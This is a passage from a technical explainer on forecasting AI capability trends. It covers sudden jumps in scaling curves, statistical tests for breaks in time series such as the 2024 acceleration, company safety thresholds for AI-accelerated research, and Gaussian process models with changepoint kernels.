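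| Training examples | 200 | 300 | 415 | 720 | 830 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A (c₁ = 1, d = 415) | 0.99993 | 0.996 | 0.933 | 0.576 | 0.500 |
| Curve B (c₁ = 2, d = 445) | 0.99993 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.381 | 0.287 |

At 200 examples, curve A has fallen by only 0.00007. If single runs typically differ from their average by 0.05, the average of 1,000 runs has an error of about 0.0016, more than twenty times the drop. Reducing the error to the size of the drop would take over half a million runs.

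Even a precise measurement of the drop would not reveal what comes next. Well before the break, the formula is approximately

y ≈ 1 − c₁·f·(x/d)^(1/f)

A larger slope change slightly further away produces almost the same early curve as a smaller one nearby. A and B differ by about 0.00002 at 300 examples, but at 830 one is at 0.500 and the other at 0.287. In principle, exact values from any stretch of the curve would determine all the constants, but a curve-fitting program working with rounded numbers has little chance of recovering them.

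Caballero and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. This applies to a second break as well as a first, so a curve that fits one jump well can still miss the next. They also found that points before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what happens after it, unless only one point lies beyond the break, since a single point can't determine a slope. Their 2026 formula is also limited in this way, because the range of the fitted points has to come close to every break.

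### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

If the curve gives no usable warning, a forecaster can look for one in a different measurement. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a smaller scale than a model that only sees a few worked examples in its prompt, and this threshold falls as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. A forecaster can therefore use small models to measure how the threshold moves with the amount of fine-tuning, then extrapolate back to almost none to estimate the threshold for a model that is only prompted.

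Like Du and colleagues, they measured scale by pre-training loss, here L. They described the jump with two straight pieces:

performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Performance stays at B until the loss falls to E, and then rises with slope A. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

They fitted both equations together, giving extra weight to the runs with the least fine-tuning data. Then, to predict the threshold for a model without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

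They fitted the equations to copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different points in its training, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to find the true thresholds. On all four benchmarks, the forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (nats are the units of loss when the logarithm is natural). They then removed the strongest 3-billion-parameter copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table shows how much more compute went into the earliest model past the threshold than into the strongest model used for the forecast.

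| Benchmark | Content | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9× |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9× |

Forecasts from weaker models than these missed by more than 0.1 nats, some by much more. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though an earlier and a later one succeeded, probably because of noise. The lead of 3.9 is measured from the earliest success. Snell and colleagues compared alternative versions of their equation on the same four benchmarks, so the test was not fully independent of the choice of formula.

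They also made a forecast that they couldn't check. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, the three available sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved at most 0.16% of the problems. The fit put the threshold about 0.15 nats beyond the largest, 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that this corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters (90% interval roughly 250 to 500 billion). Because 0.15 nats corresponds here to more than a fourfold increase in size, a tolerance of 0.1 nats can be generous for large models.

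Snell and colleagues contrast their roughly fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for tasks on which models had already started to improve. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may only bring out abilities the model already has, or it may speed up a change inside the model. They think the method could fail for models with a different architecture, and for AI agents that must combine many skills, because fine-tuning on one task may help less there. The method also needs some fine-tuned models that beat chance, because otherwise there is no threshold to track.

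*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* compares this method with a two-stage one from 2024, which predicts loss from compute and then the task score from loss. The survey describes the two-stage method as forecasting scores beyond thresholds that are already known. Snell and colleagues were trying to find a threshold that no model had yet reached.

### Splitting the questions by difficulty

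Average performance can stay flat while performance rises on some questions and falls on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on multiple-choice benchmarks and sorted the questions by how well the models below the threshold did on them. Their score is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option, counting only the options offered.

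As compute increased, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose in a U shape, while scores on the easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average barely changed. The average started to climb at about the point where scores on the easy questions began their second rise. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six benchmarks with sudden jumps, but not on three benchmarks where performance had improved steadily.

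Hard questions may contain a trap that models fall into before they learn to avoid it. On an MMLU question about which way heat *doesn't* flow, small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one.

Some "easy" questions, though, may be ones where small models gave the right option a high probability by chance, which would explain part of the later fall. One of the easiest MMLU questions by this measure asks for the sum of two long polynomials. Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, gave the right option a probability of 0.72, and the much larger Pythia-1b gave it 0.26. The smaller model was probably not doing algebra. But the pattern doesn't appear on the three steadily improving benchmarks, which suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation.

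Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast accuracy. They split the questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the threshold. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, which an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models missed. On an arithmetic benchmark, the S-curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On a benchmark of analogies, accuracy was falling slightly before the threshold, and the method still predicted a rise but overestimated its size.

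The method's lead is hard to compare with the lead from fine-tuning. Wu and Lo chose each threshold by eye from the full curve and used every model below it, so their data ran up to the jump. When they lowered the MMLU threshold by just over a third, from about 3.2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, their main version no longer captured the trend. A version with a less flexible curve for the easy questions still captured it, but was too flat on a set of questions in Persian.

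The choice of curve also partly determines the forecast. The method fits a parabola to the hard questions because U-shaped curves had been observed. A parabola that falls and begins to flatten must eventually rise, regardless of how later models perform. More flexible polynomials fitted to the same hard questions forecast badly. The method has so far worked only on multiple-choice tests, and other tasks would need a different continuous score.

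### Watching for a precursor inside the model

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a September 2026 preprint, tests whether changes inside a network give advance warning of a new ability. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starts, and tried to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

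This method forecasts when a jump will happen within one training run, whereas the other methods predict how large a model must be. The precursor can also appear without a jump following it. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself, and blocked the models from learning induction. The simple rule then gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule, which combined the precursor with other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers have already identified.

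## Detecting a break in a trend over time

A researcher who suspects a jump in a scaling curve can train more models on either side of it, but someone studying a capability trend is limited to the models that companies have released. Only 17 models set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and December 2025. With so few points, a bend that looks obvious on a plot may be due to chance, so forecasters use statistical tests that economists developed for short series.

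### Fitting a line with a break in it

If the date of a possible break is known, the forecaster can use piecewise-linear regression, fitting one least-squares line to the points before the date and another to the points after it. If the date is unknown, the forecaster fits the two lines for every candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the total of the squared errors from both lines. The forecaster has to leave out dates near either end, because a line through two points always fits perfectly.

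Two separate lines allow both a level shift and a slope change. A common variant makes the lines meet at the break:

y = a + b·t + d·max(t − τ, 0)

Here t is time, τ is the date of the break, b is the slope before it and b + d is the slope after it. This "hinge" needs one fewer constant, but it can't represent a step and can mislead badly when the data contain one. In the toy series from the first section (10, 12, 14, 26, 28, 30), two separate lines fit exactly and extend to 36 at x = 8. If the hinge must be at one of the four inner points, x = 1 and x = 4 tie for the best fit, each with an RSS of 30, barely below the 34.3 of a single straight line. With the hinge at 1, the slope rises from 2 to 5 and the forecast is 47. With the hinge at 4, the slope falls from 5 to 2 and the forecast is 36. The same data can therefore seem to show an acceleration or a slowdown, and neither hinge is at the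 step.

The RSS can't determine how many breaks to include. Two lines can always imitate one line by taking the same slope and intercept, so splitting the data never makes the fit worse, as *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) points out. A usual remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for every constant:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln n

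Here n is the number of points and p is the number of fitted constants. The forecaster fits the trend with no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on, placing the breaks where they fit best each time, and picks the number of breaks with the lowest BIC.

Suppose there are 20 points, a single line has an RSS of 10, and two lines with the best break date have an RSS of 6. The better fit lowers the first term of BIC by 20·ln(10/6), or 10.2. The break adds an intercept, a slope and a date, which raise the penalty by 3·ln 20, or 9.0. The model with the break therefore has the lower BIC, by 1.2. A second break would lower BIC further only if it brought the RSS below 3.8. A difference of 1.2 corresponds to odds of only about two to one in favor of the break, and treating the date as one ordinary constant may make the penalty too small, because the search can pick whichever date best fits the noise.

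### The F test and the cost of searching

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, asks how often a series without a break would show an improvement this large. It uses the statistic

F = ((RSS₀ − RSS₁)/k) / (RSS₁/(n − 2k))

RSS₀ comes from the single line, RSS₁ comes from the two lines, and k is the number of constants in each line, here 2. The numerator is the reduction in RSS per added constant, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. Without a break, F is usually around 1. In the example, F = (4/2)/(6/16) = 5.33.

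If the forecaster chose the break date before seeing the data, and the noise is i.i.d. and normally distributed, F exceeds 3.63 by chance in 5% of series and 5.33 in only 1.7%, so the break is clear by that standard.

But forecasters usually choose the date because the plot bends there. With at least three points on each side, 20 points allow 15 positions for the break. If the 15 tests were independent, at least one would reach an F of 5.33 in about 22% of series with no break. They aren't independent, because neighbouring positions share most of their points, so the true figure is between 1.7% and 22%. Donald Andrews's sup-F test, published in 1993, corrects for the search by comparing the largest F over all the candidate dates with a higher critical value. For two constants, with 15% of the sample left out at each end, the 5% critical value in his tables is about 5.9. The example's 5.33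 is below that, so the break is no longer significant at the 5% level if the date was found by searching rather than fixed in advance.

Andrews's tables don't quite fit a trend over time either. They assume that the explanatory variable behaves in the same way throughout the sample, so that any tenth of the data is about as informative as any other tenth. Time only moves forward, and the points at the two ends do most to determine a slope. The tables also describe large samples. A forecaster with 20 release dates should therefore simulate the bar:

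1. Generate pure noise at the actual release dates. (With normal noise, the slope and the size of the noise cancel out of F, so no trend is needed.)
2. Run the whole scan on it and record the largest F.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the value that only 5% of the simulated series exceed.

A smooth curve with no break can push sup-F above even a properly simulated threshold. For example, y = t² for t = 1 to 20 has no noise and no break. A single line fitted to it has an RSS of 17,556, and fitting a separate line to each half reduces the total to 1,056, so F is 125. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves a general version of this result: if a trend follows a polynomial curve, the test almost always reports a break with enough data. A significant result therefore rules out a single straight line, but it doesn't show that anything happened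 on the chosen date.

### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two slopes to the best models at each date and found a break in April 2024. Progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95. They had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the ratio exceeded 2, so this one fell just short of their threshold.

Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on the ECI, fitting a hinge at each of 5,000 candidate dates. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with a slope afterwards 1.85 times the slope before. BIC fell from 50.4 for a straight line to 47.0 for the hinge, which Epoch converts to odds of 5.7 to one for the break, or moderate evidence. The hinge accounts for 96.5% of the variance in the record scores, and the published figures imply that a straight line already accounts for about 94%.

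Epoch then resampled the data 2,000 times to see how much the result depends on particular models. The broken line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resampled datasets. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. So the data support a speed-up more firmly than any particular month for it. For METR's time horizon, the corresponding break comes in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. Epoch considers the two results consistent, but they are not independent, because many of the same models appear in both series.

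Epoch had compared the hinge only with a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) added smoothly accelerating curves and found that several of them also did well. The evidence that these measures accelerated is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an abrupt change in slope in April 2024.

Ho and colleagues tested how soon a break could be detected, using simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, their method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew about fourfold when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

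The method is fast, but it often raises false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

If progress doubles from 0.352 units a year, the models are only 0.09 units ahead of the old trend after three months. That is less than the 0.14-unit gap between o3 and GPT-5, which were released less than four months apart, so one unusually good release can easily look like the start of a faster trend. Ho and colleagues describe their method as a monitoring tool whose alarms should be investigated further, and they suggest that sequential tests, which are designed for data that keep arriving, might do better.

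### Two scores from the same runs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used the full sup-F procedure with simulated critical values. Its benchmark has eight machine-learning research tasks. The AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI writes the code. The paper scores the same runs in two ways. The *compute multiplier* measures how much less computing the AI needs than the best human expert to reach a given result. The *performance multiplier* compares the final results, regardless of the computing used.

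At every release date with at least three models on each side, they fitted a separate line to the logarithm of the score on each side and computed F. They used a bootstrap to estimate how large the largest F would be without a break. For each simulated series, they took the single straight line fitted to all the data, added errors drawn at random from the errors around that line, and repeated the whole scan. The p-value is the share of the 3,000 simulated series whose largest F was at least as large as the real one.

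| Score | Plotted against | Largest F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | Release date | 26.5 | below 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier | ECI | 14.5 | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier | Release date | 7.2 | 0.12 |

The last row shows why the simulation matters. An F of 7.2 clears the bar of 5.9 from Andrews's tables, but series with no break produced a value that large 12% of the time. With 17 frontier models in the fit, the tables would have given a false sense of certainty. (The bootstrap shuffles the errors as if they were independent, and a later section deals with what happens when they are not.)

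The compute multiplier's break falls on 11 December 2025, the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. To test these figures, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a second bootstrap that resampled the tasks and the runs and searched for the break afresh each time. The break landed on GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the 1,000 draws, and on GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Holding the break date fixed narrows it to 2.3 to 4.8 months, so treating the estimated date as known would have made the new trend look more certain than it is. The break's significance also depends somewhat on the two newest models. Without them, the break was significant in 82% of draws, compared with at least 91% under every other variation they tried.

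The compute multiplier breaks sharply and the performance multiplier doesn't, although both describe the same runs. This may be because small differences in performance near human level produce large differences in the compute multiplier. Late in a run, results improve slowly, so an AI that ends up slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final result much earlier. From Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rises 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier nearly triples, from 0.84 to 2.30. However, the performance multiplier may also have a break, since failing to find a significant one in 17 noisy points is only weak evidence against it. The compute multiplier is still the relevant score for somebody who wants to know how much computing an AI researcher saves, but its break shouldn't be taken as a sudden leap in the quality of the research.

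### Breaks in training compute

Researchers have also looked for breaks in the inputs to AI progress. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that, as deep learning took hold. They also identified a separate group of large-scale models, beginning in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times more compute than other systems of the time. The 2010 break was a slope change, and the 2015 break was something like a level shift for one group of models. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four to five times a year, which is a doubling every five to six months, close to the pace of the 2010s.

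Individual developers can depart from that trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, a threefold increase in nearly two and a half years. Growth of four times a year would have produced an almost thirtyfold increase. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times GPT-4 and close to the old trend. A plot of only OpenAI's models would therefore show a slowdown that doesn't appear in a plot of the largest model at each date. The estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-5 alone ranges from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

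Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. OpenAI appears to have put more of its effort into post-training, where extra compute was then bringing larger gains. In later data from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150. A forecaster who expected capability to follow total training compute would have wrongly predicted a lower score for GPT-5. A break in the trend of an input such as compute doesn't have to produce a break in capability, particularly when developers change how they use that input.

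### Why the date of a break does not reveal its cause

The usual explanation for the 2024 acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best described the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

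However, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The April estimate is still compatible with a September cause, because a hinge can place the break too early. If a new kind of model brings both a jump in scores and a steeper slope, a continuous line can't reproduce the jump, so it must steepen early to reach the new level. In Epoch AI's later data, the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Straight lines through the two groups cross in early 2024, about seven months before the first reasoning model.

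The same data also contain evidence against the reasoning explanation. The best score among models without reasoning rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points in the next eleven months. If reasoning alone explained the acceleration, these models should have kept improving at their old pace. Perhaps GPT-4 was so far above the trend in March 2023 that the following year looks slow, or perhaps better data and training methods helped both kinds of model. The early scores are too uncertain to tell. GPT-4's 90% interval alone runs from about 121 to 130.

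Epoch itself doesn't claim that reasoning alone explains the acceleration. Over the same few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), let models do more computing per answer, and had them produce written reasoning. A break in a single series can't show which of these changes caused it. Comparing series can help a little. Epoch's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, shows no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. The three measures that did accelerate lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This difference fits an explanation based on training methods, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before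 the first reasoning models, so a break there would be hard to detect.

A change in what the benchmarks measure could also produce a break, as Lewis argued. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) offers some indirect support. It uses a CUSUM test, which tracks a running sum of deviations, and dates a change in the relationship between scores on different benchmarks to early 2024. The paper warns, however, that its method can mistake a gradual trend for a structural change.

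TasteVal's comparison with the ECI shows that a general acceleration in AI capabilities can't explain the whole break of December 2025. Such an acceleration would make the compute multiplier rise faster over time without changing its relation to the ECI. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 afterwards. The rest of the break could be due to targeted training, a threshold in the skills that research needs, or the stretching of the score.

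### Safety thresholds defined as a break from trend

The cause of a break in a trend matters a great deal when a company has promised to act on the break. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares three of them. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is that the pace of progress doubles and AI itself is plausibly the cause. Google DeepMind's is only that progress accelerates substantially from historical rates.

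Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum, which is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose it partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions can amount to the same extra progress. Five times the usual pace for three months yields 15 months' worth of progress, which is 12 months ahead of schedule. Double the usual pace for a year also ends 12 months ahead. Their test compares a company's newest record-setting model with an earlier one:

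(C_new − C_old)/(t_new − t_old) ≥ 5·r₀

C is a model's ECI score, t is its release date, and r₀ is the baseline rate of progress. The two models must be at least three months apart.

Anterola and colleagues insist that r₀ come from a fixed period. Suppose the speed of progress doubles every year and the baseline is always the previous year. The ratio is then always 2 and never crosses the threshold of 5, even after four years, when progress is 16 times faster than at the start. If the baseline stays at the first year, the ratio passes 5 in the fourth year. The same problem affects anyone who refits a trend line after each release and then checks whether the newest model lies above it.

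The choice of baseline period still matters, as Anterola and colleagues' example of Claude Mythos shows. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos scored 161 in April 2026, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline runs from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly the year from February 2024, when Anthropic's models gained 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below the threshold of 5. But almost all of that baseline period comes after the April 2024 break. They also consider a baseline from 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic's earlier progress was slower by the same proportion as in Epoch's public index, a baseline from before the break would raise the ratio to about 4.9, almost at the threshold.

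Measurement error is a smaller problem for a threshold of five than for a threshold of two. The 90% intervals for recent record-setting models in Epoch AI's table are about six points wide. If the errors are independent, a rate measured over three months is uncertain by about 17 points a year in either direction, which is slightly more than the current trend itself. A measured ratio of 5 then means a true ratio of roughly 4 to 6, which is clearly an acceleration, while a measured ratio of 2 could mean anything from slightly under 1 to slightly over 3. Longer windows reduce this uncertainty, but not always enough. METR's estimate for Anthropic's index has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled.

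A threshold of this kind is also crossed late, because the progress it measures happened before the newest model was available to help with research, and a company can put off crossing it by delaying a release. Anterola and colleagues accept the lag in exchange for a minimum that every company could agree to, and suggest outside audits to deal with delayed releases. They also concede that benchmark scores alone aren't enough to establish that AI caused an acceleration. They would also look for unusually fast gains on tests of AI research, which would support that explanation, and for a matching break in training compute, which would point to a different cause. But they argue that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because defences against misuse would have less time to catch up.

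## Gaussian processes and what they predict beyond the data

A test can show that a trend has broken, but it doesn't give a forecaster a curve to extend. A broken power law requires choosing a formula in advance, and the fits described earlier give no prediction interval. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole functions. The forecaster specifies which curves are plausible before seeing the data, and the data then narrow the distribution. The narrowed distribution gives a forecast and a prediction interval at every x.

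A mean function and a kernel define the distribution. The mean function m(x) is the value the forecaster expects at x before seeing any data. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the curve's values at two inputs, so it determines how much an observation at x′ reveals about the curve at x. The values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

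k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

Here s is how far the curve typically deviates from its mean function, and ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which values stay similar. Two values one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. The kernel is *stationary*, which means it depends only on the distance between x and x′.

Each observation is the curve's value plus i.i.d. normal noise with variance σ². Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Integration with Tree-Based Models*, give the standard formulas for the mean and variance after n observations y at inputs X:

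forecast(x) = m(x) + k(x, X)·(K + σ²I)⁻¹·(y − m(X))

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)·(K + σ²I)⁻¹·k(X, x)

K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The forecast starts from the mean function and adds a weighted sum of the observed departures from it. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks near the data. A prediction interval for a new observation also includes the noise variance σ². The observed values y don't appear in the variance formula, so for a fixed kernel the interval is equally wide whether an observation is surprising or expected.

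Forecasters usually choose s, ℓ and σ² by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the data:

log p(y) = −½(y − m)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term rewards a close fit, and the second penalizes kernels that would have allowed many other datasets.

### What a jump does to a smooth kernel

Zhu and colleagues point out that if the mean function and kernel are continuous, the forecast is continuous too. A forecaster who wants a step in the curve has to add it by hand or infer it from the data.

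The toy series from the first section (10, 12, 14, 26, 28, 30 at x = 0 to 5) shows what happens otherwise. With a constant mean of 20, s = 10, ℓ = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the fitted curve turns the step into a ramp, climbing smoothly from 14.3 at x = 2 to 25.7 at x = 3 and passing through 20 halfway. The curve also overshoots on both sides of the step. It dips to 11.9 at x = 1.5 and reaches 28.1 at x = 3.5, where two lines with a level shift give 13 and 27.

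The jump also distorts the length scale. With the other constants held fixed, the marginal likelihood of the six points is about 20 times higher at ℓ = 1 than at ℓ = 3. Without the step (10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, with a mean of 15), it is more than 100 times higher at ℓ = 3 than at ℓ = 1. A single steep stretch therefore leads to a short length scale for the whole series, including the parts where the curve is nearly straight. The short length scale allows unobserved wiggles in those parts and makes the data's influence fade sooner beyond the last point.

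Whether the step counts as a break depends on the length scale. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (Isupova, Kuzin and colleagues, 2026) defines a break as a change in any constant of the mean function, the kernel or the noise. One of its tests computes (y − m)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m) over a window of recent points. If nothing has changed and the constants are known, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per point. For six points, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if the number is below 1.2 or above 14.4. The toy series gives 3.9 with ℓ = 1 and about 20 with ℓ = 3. The test would therefore detect the step if the forecaster had learned a long length scale from earlier data, but not if they had fitted the length scale to the step itself.

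### The return to the mean function

Far from the data, every entry of k(x, X) is close to zero, so the correction to the mean function vanishes and the variance levels off at s². The table continues the toy example past x = 5, first with a constant mean of 20 and then with the least-squares line as the mean function. Both cases use the same kernel and a noise variance of 1.

| x | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
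| Forecast, constant mean of 20 | 27.3 | 21.8 | **20.2** |
| Forecast, least-squares line as mean | 35.9 | 40.7 | **45.2** |
| Standard deviation of a new observation | 7.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the constant mean, the forecast falls as soon as the data end, although y rose at every step. Both models fit the observed points closely, but their forecasts differ by 25 at x = 8. The data near the edge have almost no effect on this gap. Raising the last observation from 30 to 40 would increase the constant-mean model's forecast at x = 8 by 0.2, while raising the model's mean from 20 to 30 would increase it by 9.9.

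Each 95% interval treats its mean function as known, so it leaves out uncertainty about which mean function is right. At x = 8, the interval is about 0 to 40 with the constant mean and 25 to 65 with the line. The model also assumes that uncertainty levels off away from the data, so the interval is no wider at x = 80 than at x = 8, which is hard to defend for a trend in AI capabilities.

Stationary kernels do badly in practice too. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 forecasting methods on a benchmark of 97 time-series datasets. The Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel had an average rank of 12.4, ahead of only the simplest baseline. Repeating the value from the previous season did better, at 9.7.

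### Kernels that allow for growth or a break

A forecaster can avoid fixing the slope of the mean function in advance by adding a linear kernel:

k(x, x′) = a² + b²·(x − c)(x′ − c)

This is the covariance of a straight line with a random height at c (standard deviation a) and a random slope (standard deviation b). Adding it to the squared exponential makes the forecast return to an estimated line, with a variance that keeps growing. With very wide priors on height and slope, the toy forecast at x = 8 is again 45.2, but the 95% interval widens to about 8 to 83 because it includes uncertainty about the slope. The forecast hasn't improved because this kernel still assumes one slope holds throughout and treats the step as a local departure from the line.

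The length scale can also vary with x. One such *non-stationary* kernel is

k(x, x′) = s²·√(2ℓ(x)ℓ(x′)/(ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²))·exp(−(x − x′)²/(ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²))

Making the length scale ℓ(x) short around the jump and long elsewhere removes the unwanted wiggles. The model then represents the jump as fast but continuous change. Beyond the data, the forecaster still has to choose ℓ(x), and the forecast still returns to the mean function.

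A *changepoint kernel* switches between two kernels at a break τ:

k(x, x′) = (1 − w(x))·k₁(x, x′)·(1 − w(x′)) + w(x)·k₂(x, x′)·w(x′)

The weight w(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − τ)/δ)) moves from 0 to 1 around τ, and δ sets how gradual the switch is. As δ approaches zero, the curves before and after τ become independent, so observations from before τ don't help predict later ones. *Sequential Bayesian Prediction in the Presence of Changepoints and Faults* uses kernels that model such changes and averages the forecast over their unknown constants, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one date for the break.

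With a changepoint kernel, the long-range forecast still depends on k₂ and the mean. If k₂ is a squared exponential and the mean is 20, the toy forecast at x = 8 is still close to 20. If k₂ is a linear kernel with wide priors, the forecast follows the line through 26, 28 and 30 to 36.

If the forecaster believes that the step left the slope alone, discarding the early points wastes information. A level-shift kernel keeps one line throughout and adds a random offset after τ:

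k(x, x′) = a² + b²·(x − c)(x′ − c) + d²·H(x − τ)·H(x′ − τ)

H is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and d is the typical size of the step. The forecast is again 36, but with a narrower interval, because all six points now help to estimate the slope. The table compares the options, using a noise variance of 1 and wide priors on every line. In the last two rows, the break is assumed to lie between x = 2 and x = 3.

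| Model | Forecast at x = 8 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, constant mean of 20 | 20.2 | 0 to 40 |
| Squared exponential, least-squares line as mean | 45.2 | 25 to 65 |
| Squared exponential plus linear kernel | 45.2 | 8 to 83 |
| Changepoint kernel, separate line on each side | 36 | 30 to 42 |
| Level-shift kernel, shared slope | 36 | 31 to 41 |

If steps of 10 arrive every three units, the true value is 46. Both models with a built-in break exclude 46, because they allow for exactly one step, which has already happened. The two models that return to a straight line have intervals containing both 36 and 46, but those intervals are 40 and 75 units wide.

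Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010), in *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, allow any number of breaks. They don't put the break into the kernel. They track the *run length* r, the number of observations since the last break, and fit a separate Gaussian process to each possible current segment:

p(next | past) = Σᵣ p(next | last r observations)·p(r | past)

With each new observation, the run either continues or resets to zero. The probability of a reset is the *hazard*, which Saatçi and colleagues hold constant in their experiments. The method gives more weight to the run lengths that predicted the new value well. They note that an earlier changepoint kernel, from 2009, implicitly assumed at most one break in its window of past data.

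They tested the method on the lowest yearly water levels of the Nile from 622 to 1284. A better measuring device probably caused a break in 715. The version that lets the kernel's constants change at each break detected only one break with complete certainty, shortly after that date. But adding breaks did not improve the forecasts of the plain time-series version, which kept the same constants in every segment.

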